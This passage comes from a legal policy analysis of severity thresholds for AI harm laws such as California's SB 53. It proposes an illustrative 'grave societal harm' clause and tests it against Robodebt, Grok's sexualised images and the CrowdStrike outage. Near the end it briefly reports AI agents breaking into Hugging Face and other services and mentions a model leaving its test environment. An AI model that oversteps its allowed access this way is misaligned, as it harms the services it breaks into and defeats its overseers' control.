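Gomez and colleagues note that SB 53's "single incident" wording leaves out harms that accumulate. EU financial law addresses this problem by counting several small incidents as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause, happen at least twice within six months and together meet the criteria. Firms must check for such series every month. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a parallel rule for digital services also adds up incidents over six months, but the total has to meet the criteria for financial damage, so a series that harmed many people but caused little financial damage would not qualify.

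For AI, Gomez and colleagues propose three kinds of shared cause, each with its own time window:

| Shared cause | Example | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | the same model, training data or software component | about 30 days |
| Contextual | the same way of deploying different systems, such as companion chatbots | about 60 days |
| Capability | the same behaviour in independently built models, such as flattery | about 90 days |

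The windows are longer where investigators need more time to notice a connection. That suits an alarm system, but for a definition of slow harm it would be better to keep counting for as long as the cause persists. Otherwise, if a model removes voters only in the month before each election, and elections are two years apart, every election starts a new cluster.

How broadly the law defines a cause also matters. A developer is well placed to find technical links in its own records, but only a central body with data from several companies could spot the same behaviour in competing models. Defining a common cause as "the same model" is too broad by itself. If a billion people use a model and it seriously wrongs one in 10,000 of them, there are 100,000 victims, but some may have lost a benefit and others a job, through unrelated mistakes. The three-country version of the AI Act's "widespread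 infringement" offers a suitable limit because it requires common features, such as the same unlawful practice or the same infringed interest.

### Whether a model can have a policy

The definition of crimes against humanity connects separate acts through the policy of a state or an organisation. This test works for AI harms if people made the relevant decision. An agency that orders its staff to accept every fraud alert from a model has a policy, even if nobody designed the model to be unfair.

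It works badly if the behaviour is unintended. Suppose a hiring model learns from old records to reject applicants from certain districts, and neither its developer nor the employers know. Judges can infer a policy from repeated crimes, but software repeats its mistakes with great regularity and without anyone wanting the result. The pattern would prove that the rejections had a common cause, not that anybody had chosen them. (Machine-learning researchers do call the rule by which a system selects its actions a "policy", but that is a different use of the word.)

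Once the employer finds out, it makes a decision if it keeps using the model, though under the ICC's rules inaction alone would rarely be enough to establish a policy. An AI law could avoid this difficulty by treating acts as linked if they share a model, a deployment or a policy.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes a case for removing intent from criminal law as well, by holding developers strictly liable when their AI agents cause systemic risks to society. Strict liability makes people responsible for a result even if they were neither malicious nor careless. The model is chemical manufacturing, where strict liability applies to substances that escape into air or water. An inspector can measure a chemical in a river but has no comparable way to measure a "systemic risk". A crime without a mental element needs an especially clear description of the harm, which this proposal lacks.

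### When the baseline is already moving

The kind of baseline that the Environmental Liability Directive uses is hard to estimate for many AI harms, because the conditions around the model are changing too.

Suppose employers in a region with 100,000 clerical jobs adopt an AI system, and two years later 85,000 of those jobs remain, a loss of 15,000 from the starting point. But clerical work had already been shrinking by 3% a year, so about 94,100 jobs would have remained without the system, and the loss against that trend is about 9,100. A similar region that didn't adopt the system now has 91,000 jobs, which suggests a loss of 6,000. If the law set its threshold at 10,000 jobs, the choice of baseline would decide whether the loss met it.

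The comparison region may not be a fair one either, because its employers probably use other AI systems and some of its work may have moved to the region with the new system. Biologists studying a spill can sometimes compare the damage with a stretch of river it did not reach, but it will be increasingly hard to find an economy unaffected by AI.

Measuring harm to information has the same problem. To measure the harm from large numbers of synthetic articles, a researcher would have to estimate what people would have read and believed without them, while search engines, social networks and rival models were all changing. Harm to trust is even harder to measure, because a fall in trust isn't always harmful. For example, if officials have started approving a model's decisions without reading them, people who trust those officials less are better informed.

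Regular monitoring would help. Gomez and colleagues suggest tracking how common a problem is and reporting a spike or a sustained increase. They warn that without shared definitions each developer sets its own baseline. Reliable baselines would need years of data, most of it held by the companies, which would probably have to pool it. Each year might also be compared only with the one before, so that a slow decline never counts as a change.

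Baselines are much simpler to set where people have legal entitlements. For example, a qualified voter should be on the roll, and a family with a valid claim should receive its benefit. An investigator can compare what happened with what the law required, without estimating a trend.

### The case against borrowing

AI harm may have no equivalent of damaged land, which has boundaries and which inspectors can revisit. Smuha concedes that societal harm is less tangible, visible and measurable than an oil spill. This is a serious problem for measuring trust or the health of a democracy, but less so for wrongful decisions about people, which often leave records. Counting people may even be better than measuring area, as the ecocide panel thought when it rejected a fixed area.

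Critics can also point out that many of the older tests, including ENMOD and the definition of crimes against humanity, assume a state actor or a guilty mind. A legislature can borrow a measure of harm without the intent requirement, because intent belongs to the rules about who is to blame. The Environmental Liability Directive can apply to businesses that did nothing wrong, and the duty to prevent cross-border harm doesn't depend on intent.

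The best argument for measuring harm in deaths and dollars is that they are easier to count. Doctors certify deaths and insurers value buildings, whereas nobody may count wrongly rejected claims until an auditor looks for them. But Gomez and colleagues warn that thresholds favour harms that are easy to quantify over those that are diffuse or fall mainly on marginalised groups. It is probably most practical to add a few other harms that investigators can count to the thresholds, and to leave the vaguest ones to monitoring.

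### An illustrative clause

The following clause is illustrative and does not come from any law or bill, and its figures are placeholders. It is meant for duties to plan for and report a harm, like those in SB 53, and would be unsuitable for defining a crime.

> (1) A "grave societal harm" is serious harm to a protected interest that is widespread or long-lasting, and to which an AI model materially contributes through one act or several linked acts.
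>
> (2) The protected interests are:
> (a) a person's liberty, vote, legal status and freedom from unlawful surveillance, and the income, housing, health care and education to which national or international law entitles that person;
> (b) the ability of elections, courts and essential public services to perform their legal functions.
>
> (3) Harm is serious if it removes all or most of a protected interest for at least 30 days, or on a date that cannot be repeated, such as polling day.
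>
> (4) Harm is widespread if it affects more than 1 million people, more than 5% of a state's population, or more than half of an ethnic, national or religious group of at least 10,000 people in a state.
>
> (5) Harm is long-lasting if at least 10,000 people still lack the protected interest after a year, or probably will. A person lacks a payment or service until everything overdue has been provided.
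>
> (6) The failure of an institution affects everyone who depends on it.
>
> (7) Acts are linked if they cause the same kind of harm and result from the same model, deployment or policy, whether or not anyone intended the harm and regardless of the time between the acts.
>
> (8) The extent of a harm is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the act or linked acts, estimated from the best information available.

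Paragraph 1 combines "and" with "or", as the ecocide panel's test does. Using only "or" would include a trivial annoyance to a million people, while using only "and" would exclude a case where a government locked up a million people for eleven months. The definition doesn't list routes to harm, such as weapons or cyberattacks, because a model can do great damage while doing the job its user gave it. The phrase "materially contributes" comes from SB 53 and can cover a model whose decisions a human approved.

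The list in paragraph 2 leaves out trust, because a fall in trust is hard to measure and sometimes justified. It also leaves out total employment, because the baseline is too uncertain. That omission matters, since mass unemployment could be one of the largest non-lethal harms. Property is left out because SB 53 already covers it, though paragraph 7 could be added to the property test so that 200,000 linked frauds counted together. The reference to international law is there to stop a government from abolishing a right and then claiming that nobody had been entitled to it.

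The 30-day requirement in paragraph 3 excludes brief failures, such as a tax website that is down for an afternoon. Polling day needs an exception because losing the vote on that day can be as bad as losing it for a year. An election that went ahead with misled voters would probably still fall outside the clause, unless the deception was bad enough to stop the election from performing its function.

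Paragraph 4 combines a number and a share, which coincide at a population of 20 million. Under it, the small country's 40,000 lost benefits would be widespread, but the large country's 400,000 would not. The large country's losses would still qualify under paragraph 5 if 10,000 of those people were waiting for money a year later. Without the minimum of 10,000, a test of "severe and long-lasting" could count one person's wrongful imprisonment as a societal catastrophe. The test in paragraph 5 is whether people still lack the interest, not whether they can recover past losses, because nobody can recover a missed vote and every such loss would count as permanent.

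Paragraph 7 replaces the single-incident limit and has no time window, so removals before three successive elections would count together. Because it requires the "same kind of harm", a regulator could not add up all the unrelated mistakes of a popular model. Paragraph 8 follows the Environmental Liability Directive, and an investigator would usually start from what people were legally entitled to.

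Wrongly removing the four million voters from a roll would meet this definition, but the model's developer might not know that a government was using the model for that purpose. A legislature that adopted such a clause would therefore need to place some of the duties on the organisations that deploy models, which SB 53 does not do.

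## The tests applied to three recorded cases

Severity tests can give opposite results for the same event. Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people that they owed the government money. The chatbot Grok made millions of sexualised images in late 2025 and early 2026, many of them of real people. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world in July 2024. All three events meet a test that joins "severe", "widespread" and "long-lasting" with "or", and probably none meets a test that joins them with "and". The mixed test from the 2021 ecocide definition probably covers Robodebt and the Grok images but not the outage.

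Of the three cases, only Grok involves a frontier AI system. Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic, and the outage came from an ordinary software fault. Both are useful here because their facts are much better known than those of most AI incidents.

The adjectives need cut-offs, and these are mostly the placeholder figures from the illustrative clause above:

- **Severe:** at least 10,000 people lose all or most of a protected interest for 30 days or more.
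- **Widespread:** the harm affects more than 1 million people, or more than 5% of a country's population.
- **Long-lasting:** at least 10,000 people still lack what they lost after a year.

This section adds a minimum of 10,000 people for "severe" to match the clause's minimum for "long-lasting". The clause's list of protected interests is also too short for these events. It omits health and control over sexual images of oneself, so the Grok case would fail regardless of the number of victims. The results below treat both interests as protected.

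SB 53's harm threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The pattern test, as applied here, is whether similar acts recurred under the policy of a state or an organisation. A crime against humanity also requires an attack on civilians, and that requirement would almost certainly rule out all three cases.

### Robodebt: small debts over four years

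From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used tax records to look for people who had received too much in benefits. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes how the system spread a person's income evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging would give an income of A$500 in every fortnight, so the student would appear to have been overpaid. People who couldn't explain the difference were left with a debt. The government now admits that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied only on averaging.

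It claimed at least A$1.763 billion in such debts from about 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or roughly A$2,000 each. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, a figure that probably includes people whose debts did not depend on averaging. The BBC's *Robodebt* dates the start of the scheme to 2016, but the one-year difference does not change the result of any test.

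A Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to Information Age, the debts contributed to the suicides of two young men, and the Commission was confident there had been other such tragedies. The court refers to "many documented cases" of deaths connected with a debt but gives no total.

The average loss was fairly small, but the people affected often had very little money. Some went without food, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The harm counts as severe if about one person in 43 developed a serious illness or lost most of a month's income, which seems likely. The settlement may provide better evidence. It has about 125,000 registered claimants and pays up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. The administrator will have assessed many of these illnesses by the end of July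 2028, when individual payments should be finished.

Robodebt was long-lasting, because anyone who paid in the first three years went without the money for more than a year. It was not widespread, because even the higher count is far below 1 million people and only about 2% of Australia's population. The scheme therefore meets the "or" test, fails the "and" test and probably meets the mixed test, since it was long-lasting and probably severe.

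Robodebt fails SB 53's harm thresholds on the most likely reading. The money collected was worth only about US$550 million, and the rest of the A$1.763 billion was demanded but never paid. Deaths and serious psychiatric injuries may well have exceeded 50, but they followed from hundreds of thousands of separate debts over four years, which are hard to call a single incident. The departments in charge also seem to have treated the harms as separate cases. Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reports that individual deaths may have led to internal reviews of those cases, but never to a substantive review of the scheme.

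The clearest result is that the scheme meets the pattern test. The Cabinet had approved it, and officials used one method on hundreds of thousands of people. The government continued the scheme after tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging and its own lawyers warned that it was unlawful. The claimants alleged that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. That claim was settled before trial, but the pattern test requires only a policy, not proof of what officials knew.

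Robodebt ranks highest of the three cases on scale, scope and irremediability. Refunds can restore money but not lives, and the judge thought no payment could ever be adequate.

### Grok: millions of images, but how many people?

Grok is built into the social network X. On December 23 and 24, 2025, its developer, xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence), added a button for editing images that other people had posted, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Within days, users were asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok's account posted the results publicly.

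Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted over 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. They examined 525,000 images with two AI models, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

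The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images over eleven days, including images of men and children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group classed 12,995 images in a random sample of 20,000 as sexualised, then applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made. The group counted images of people in swimwear or underwear, so the total includes much more than nudity.

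Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain because it comes from only 101 sampled images. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging ages from pictures adds uncertainty. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 2% of a separate set of over 20,000 images showed people who looked 18 or younger, but that figure isn't limited to sexualised images.

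Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gives a far lower estimate. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, found about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on December 31, while the Center's total works out at 190 a minute. Much of the gap probably comes from what each counted, since Copyleaks looked only for nonconsensual images in the stream it was watching. The Canadian regulator took no position on the exact number.

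These are all counts of images, and no published estimate gives the number of people in them. Conger and colleagues mention an older forum for sexual deepfakes that had 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 each. At that rate, Grok's images would show roughly 160,000 to 265,000 people. That may be too low, because users also targeted ordinary people, who might each appear only once or twice. If the average were below three, 3 million images would show over a million people. Some of the people may have agreed to the pictures or may not exist, which would lower the count of those harmed. The harm was probably not widespread by the 1 million cut-off, but this could easily be wrong.

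The harm was severe. The Canadian regulator found a real risk of significant harm, including psychological harm, damaged reputations and lost jobs. Even on the lower estimates of the number of people, the test is met if only about 4% to 6% of them lost control of a sexual image for a month. On January 15, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X, and people could open some removed images through a direct link, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

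The harm was probably long-lasting too, though a full year has not quite passed. Strangers still have the copies they saved even after X deletes a post. The images therefore meet the "or" test and probably the mixed test. They would meet the "and" test only if more than a million people were affected.

SB 53's harm thresholds probably exclude them. There were no known deaths or large property losses, so meeting the thresholds would depend on psychiatric injury. If a court accepted that as "serious injury" and treated the whole episode as one incident, 51 injured people would be enough. There were so many victims that this number is quite possible, but no regulator has counted the injuries.

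The pattern test is the hardest to apply. The images came from the same tool and similar requests, but users made those requests. The companies told the Canadian regulator that they never intended Grok to make such images and that "adversarial users" had got around its safeguards. Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, 2026. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026) reports Virginia's allegations that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" and that the companies marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users. If a court agrees, the images would look much more like the result of a company policy.

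Some of the evidence suggests neglect instead. xAI's privacy assessment rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X's three annual risk reports to the EU didn't assess Grok. But Vergnolle also argues that the safeguards were left out deliberately, for the sake of speed and market value. The companies' response gives some support to both views. They started their crisis protocol on December 28, but took more than ten days to introduce the main technical restrictions.

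The Canadian regulator found in June 2026 that the companies had broken privacy law, which they dispute. It did not find that they wanted the images. The European Commission has not finished its investigation, and the British one was still open in October, when Ofcom updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

The Grok images rank second to Robodebt on scale, scope and irremediability. They gravely violated many people, and the harm is very hard to undo, but unlike Robodebt, they have no known link to any deaths.

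### CrowdStrike: a very wide outage that soon ended

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its security software for Windows. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers needed repair by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices belonged to large organisations, so the failure disrupted airlines, hospitals, banks, broadcasters and emergency call centres. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

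The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again by July 29.

The outage was widespread, since it must have disrupted the lives of well over a million people. It wasn't long-lasting, and very few people can have lost health care or another protected interest for 30 days. It therefore meets the "or" test but fails the "and" test and the mixed test. It also fails the pattern test, because it resulted from one mistaken update rather than a policy of crashing computers.

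It is unclear whether this incident meets the SB 53 test. It was plainly a single incident, and the estimated losses were more than five times the property threshold. But much of that sum was lost business, and the computers mostly worked again after repair. A court would have to decide whether a cancelled flight or a closed shop counts as a "loss of property".

The outage ranks third of the three cases on scale, scope and irremediability combined. Its scope was enormous, but most victims suffered only inconvenience or a financial loss that money could repair. It might still count as a severe impact because of its scope, since the UN guide requires only one of the three characteristics.

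### The results side by side

A dagger (†) marks a result that turns on a fact that is disputed or that nobody has measured.

| | Robodebt | Grok images | CrowdStrike outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | probably † | yes | no |
| Widespread | no | probably not † | yes |
| Long-lasting | yes | probably † | no |
| **SB 53 harm counts** | not met | probably not met † | unclear |
| **"Or" test** | met | met | met |
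| **"And" test** | not met | probably not met † | not met |
| **Mixed test** | probably met † | probably met † | not met |
| **Pattern test** | met | unclear † | not met |
| **Scale, scope and irremediability** | first | second | third |

The "or" test is too inclusive to define catastrophe. The outage meets it just by being widespread, and so would an hour's failure of a popular messaging app. This matters less for a duty to report incidents, since a government has good reason to want a report on an outage that stops airlines and hospitals.

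The bigger problem with SB 53's thresholds is that they exclude too much. If lost business counts as lost property, the outage meets them but Robodebt still does not. Losses from cancelled flights could then contribute to a finding of catastrophe, but deaths linked to false debts could not. Robodebt's losses were small for most people and came from a long series of decisions, whereas the outage's losses came all at once and were easy to add up.

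The "and" test excludes Robodebt for a different reason, which is that 433,000 people is too few. The mixed test includes it because a severe harm can qualify by lasting a long time. But this result depends on counting the worst-affected victims separately. If most of the victims had to suffer severely, the mixed test would probably exclude Robodebt as well, because the average loss was about A$2,000.

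The pattern test is the only one that clearly includes Robodebt and clearly excludes the outage. It works less well for Grok, where the victims' losses would be the same whether the company's safeguards were weak by choice or through neglect. A legislature concerned with the size of the harm could instead use the illustrative clause's broader link, which doesn't require proof of a policy.

### Moving one cut-off

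Lowering the threshold for "widespread" from 1 million people to 400,000 would make Robodebt widespread, and it would then probably meet the "and" test too. At 500,000, the result would depend on whether a court used 433,000 or 526,000 as the number of people affected. The mixed test would give the same result for Robodebt at any of these thresholds, because the scheme was long-lasting anyway.

The limit for "severe" matters more to the outage. If losing health care for a single day were enough, and the outage delayed treatment that long for 10,000 patients, it would be severe as well as widespread, and so would meet the mixed test. A 30-day requirement excludes it, as would a two-week one.

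The result for Robodebt is uncertain mainly because it depends on the minimum number of people who must be severely harmed. If the minimum is 10,000, the scheme probably qualifies. If it is 100,000, nearly one victim in four would have to show a severe loss, which is far less likely. With a minimum of one, the scheme would clearly qualify because of the two known suicides, but so would almost any large administrative failure that severely harmed one person.

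Lowering SB 53's thresholds would do much less to make Robodebt qualify. The two suicides would meet a casualty threshold of one death, and the money collected would meet a property threshold of $500 million. But the deaths and the losses would still have to come from a single incident, and each person had received a separate debt.

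## Fair notice, proof and who decides

A threshold that uses words such as "serious" and "widespread" can be fair to AI developers if it triggers only a duty to assess, plan or report. American courts accept considerable vagueness in rules for businesses, especially when the penalty is a fine, but much less in criminal law. The Rome Statute requires ICC judges to resolve ambiguity in the accused's favour. Proof is often a harder problem than vagueness, because evidence of an AI harm may appear late or exist only in a company's files. California's Department of Technology must review some of SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027, but not the one that sets the harm threshold.

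### How much vagueness the law allows

Article 22(2) of the Rome Statute requires judges to construe the definition of a crime strictly and forbids them to extend it by analogy. If the definition is ambiguous, they must choose the reading that favours the accused. Suppose a commander expected an attack to ruin a river for five years, and "long-term" could mean either more than a season or at least ten years. If the usual methods of interpretation leave both readings open, the judges must choose ten years and acquit. A vague crime therefore stays in force but tends to cover less conduct, which adds to the worry that the 2021 ecocide definition is too vague.

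An American court can go further and strike down a vague law. The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. The law must also guide police and prosecutors well enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement.

The Supreme Court applied this rule to a sentencing law in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm as a felon, which normally carried at most ten years in prison. The Armed Career Criminal Act required at least fifteen for people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. One clause of the Act counted a felony as violent if it involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Prosecutors argued that one of Johnson's earlier crimes, possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, met this definition.

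The Court found that clause uncertain in two ways. Judges had to imagine how people ordinarily commit a crime and estimate the risk involved, and they had no guide to how much risk was enough. The Court had failed to find a workable test in four earlier cases. But it did not doubt that a law could apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what somebody had actually done, so the word "serious" did not by itself make the clause too vague.

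A company could argue that assessing a new model is just as speculative, because the developer also has to consider events that have not happened. The comparison is imperfect, because the developer is examining a real model, with test results and some knowledge of its customers, and faces a fine under SB 53 rather than fifteen years in prison. A law that made it a crime to "create a serious risk of harm to society" would be much closer to the clause the Court struck down.

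*Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) is more relevant to duties like those in SB 53. A village in Illinois required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, and a record shop that also sold smoking accessories argued that the phrase was too vague. The Court upheld the ordinance. It reasoned that businesses can be expected to read the rules that affect them, and can often ask the authorities what a rule means. It also said that courts should tolerate more vagueness where penalties are civil, because mistakes have less severe consequences.

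A qualitative harm threshold would probably survive a fair-notice challenge in a law like SB 53, because the law's penalties are civil and its heavier duties fall on companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue, which can afford lawyers. SB 53 already contains several qualitative terms, including "material" risk, "serious injury" and "meaningful" human oversight.

Free speech protections could change that result. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Court said that perhaps the most important factor is whether a law threatens constitutional rights. SB 53 makes companies publish documents, and courts may decide that a model's output is speech. A threshold based on "serious harm to public debate" would therefore be much riskier than one based on the number of people wrongly removed from a voter roll.

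Reporting duties also give companies an easy way to handle doubt. A developer unsure whether an incident qualifies can report it anyway, and SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, so a cautious report need not cause bad publicity. Someone unsure whether an act is a crime can be safe only by not doing it, and may give up something lawful. A duty to assess and plan falls between the two, because each extra risk costs money to study.

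SB 53 already excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. A legislature could give the same protection to a developer that recorded a reasonable but mistaken judgement that a harm fell below the threshold.

### When evidence is late, missing or private

Some harms take years to appear, and a duty to plan would be useless if it began only afterwards. A law can instead be based on what was likely when the company made its decision, as in the ecocide panel's "substantial likelihood" standard. The illustrative clause treats a harm as long-lasting if at least 10,000 people will probably still lack something after a year. Suppose a faulty model cuts 40,000 people off from benefits and the agency restores 2,000 a month. After three months, a regulator can forecast that 16,000 will still be waiting at the end of the year.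 If the agency then hires more staff and restores 3,000 a month, the forecast falls to 7,000, below the limit. A likelihood standard lets the regulator act early, but some of its forecasts will be wrong.

The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia had little information about environmental damage and still found that the damage fell short of the legal threshold. A legislature can decide in advance who bears the risk when nobody has measured a harm. ENMOD's negotiators did this in part by presuming that certain events, such as tsunamis, were grave enough. An AI law could require the benefits agency to keep its case files and let a regulator estimate the harm from a random sample. If an auditor checked 400 of 200,000 refusals and found 60 wrong, the estimate would be 30,000 wrongful refusals, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23,000 to 37,000. The law could presume that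 estimate to be correct unless the agency produced a better one.

When a harm has several causes, a regulator may be unable to isolate the model's part. A wrongful refusal might result from a model's score, an out-of-date tax record and an official who approved the decision too quickly. SB 53 requires only that the model would "materially contribute" to the harm, not that it be the sole cause. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers software, makes causation easier to prove in compensation claims. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume that a defect caused the damage once the claimant shows that this is likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it.

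A presumption of this kind could be harsh on a developer whose model played a small part. But a severity threshold measures the size of the harm, not each party's share of the blame. A regulator could count all 30,000 refusals towards the threshold and consider the developer's share only when setting a penalty.

Developers also hold much of the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. A developer that removes passages from a published document must keep the full version for five years. Large developers must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. Members of the public can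 also report incidents.

These duties depend on what triggers a report. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The threshold was apparently clear, but it excluded an important incident. The EU's broader definition has not produced reliable reporting either. Bastians and Herbosch note that OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. They suggest that uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason.

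A better rule would require developers to report events they can easily recognise, such as a model leaving its test environment, and let the regulator decide how severe the harm was. But a developer can't report what only its customers know. The benefits agency has the files on the families it refused, so it needs its own reporting duty.

### Who should fix the meaning

Somebody has to decide whether "widespread" means 400,000 people or a million. That choice would probably determine whether Robodebt meets a test that requires harm to be widespread, lasting and severe.

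| Who decides | Certainty | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature, in a schedule (a list attached to the act) | high | usually slow | strongest, because voters can replace the members |
| Agency, by guidance | fairly high if courts follow it | faster | depends on the powers the legislature gave it |
| Expert panel | can be high, but only if someone adopts its advice | fast | strong on technical facts, weak on political choices |
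| Courts, case by case | low until appeals are over | slowest | strong for deciding a dispute, weaker for making policy |

Legislatures can revise a threshold quickly. New York replaced its threshold of 100 casualties with California's lower one about three months after the governor signed the original. A bigger concern is that fixed numbers may become outdated. The Institute for Law & AI's *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025) warned California's expert group that this is especially likely with discrete, quantitative thresholds. It gave the example of computing power, which becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities as training becomes more efficient. A threshold based on the number of victims should stay relevant much longer, since a million people losing the vote will be as serious in ten years as it is now.

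Agency guidance can settle what a legal term means before anyone is penalised. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, describes the alternative, in which companies guess, prosecutors and private plaintiffs sue, and judges give conflicting rulings for years. He also expects agencies may have to hire technologists to write good guidance. If they rely on the companies' staff instead, the companies may shape their own obligations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal proposal for using "severe risk" in its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability without defining it, and for leaving a federal agency to develop evaluation methods with the companies being evaluated.

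An expert panel can work quickly. The ecocide panel took about half a year, though legislatures then changed its text. Experts can estimate how many people a failure would affect, but they have no special authority to decide how much of that harm the public should accept. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of elected British politicians, listed defining "the harms and acceptable risks" as the first gap in AI regulation.

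A permanent commission could give experts more power. The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026) summarises a proposed ballot measure that would have created a commission of seven appointed specialists. Companies would have had to send the commission safety plans covering several kinds of harm, including workforce displacement, which SB 53 leaves out.

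Courts can see what happened, but they can clarify a word only when someone brings a case. ICC judges took six years, from 2008 to 2014, to reject the view that a "policy" requires a systematic attack. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, so judges may have few chances to interpret the harm threshold.

The legislature should probably choose the protected interests and how the criteria combine, because those are political choices. It could let an agency adjust the figures within set limits after consulting experts. Companies would then know the range in advance, and the figures could change without a new act.

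### California's review of its definitions

California has twice considered letting officials change legal definitions by regulation. A version of the vetoed SB 1047 (California Legislature, *CA SB1047*) would have required a new state division to update one of the bill's definitions every year. SB 53 originally let the Attorney General change which developers it covered. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns and instead required the Department of Technology to make recommendations.

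The department can only recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model, and the legislature must pass them. This change is easy to miss. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reproduced statements from the bill's author and sponsors that still described the Attorney General's power, and Curl wrote that the department "can update" the definition.

The department must report by January 1, 2027 and every year after that. California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the statute, which limits the recommendations to three terms: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider:

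- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards;
- the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies;
- whether a company can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will apply;
- how simple the definition is to use;
- whether outsiders can check the result.

The department accepted comments until June 1, 2026, and said it might publish all of them with the senders' names. It does not appear to have published any. California's register of reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no reports from the department as of August, and the report is due in less than four weeks.

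The last three considerations would also help judge a harm threshold. SB 53's most exact number, 10^26 computing operations, does badly on them. Curl points out that Alibaba has not disclosed how much computing power it used to train its Qwen models. If a company adapts a Qwen model, neither the company nor a regulator may be able to tell whether the total computing power used exceeds the limit. An auditor with access to the files could more easily check a count of wrongful benefit refusals.

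*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from the governor's expert group, recommended ways to change both the metric and the value of the thresholds that determine which developers a law covers. The yearly review applies this advice to those thresholds, but the legislature did not order a similar review of the harm threshold.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The summary could show how well the reporting system works, but it may never include harms outside the definition of a critical safety incident. Legislators might then mistake a short list of incidents for evidence that the definition is adequate.

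Larger changes may come from elsewhere in the state government. On November 18, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing and expand incident reporting. The announcement does not propose a new definition of catastrophic risk, but wider reporting might help by giving legislators evidence about harms that the current definition excludes.

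### The case for plain counts

The strongest argument for counting deaths and dollars is that it limits officials' discretion. An official who can decide whether a model has seriously harmed democracy could use that power against a company whose model criticises the government. Fabricating 51 deaths would be much harder. One of the main purposes of the American rule against vague laws is to prevent arbitrary enforcement, which matters even when the penalty is only a fine.

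But counts also depend on judgement. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, the official death toll stood at 64 for months. In August 2018 the island's government adopted an estimate of 2,975, which researchers at George Washington University had calculated by comparing deaths after the storm with the number expected without it. The lower figure exceeds California's threshold of 50 but not the 100 in New York's original law, so the result of a legal test could depend on whether officials used death certificates or a statistical baseline.

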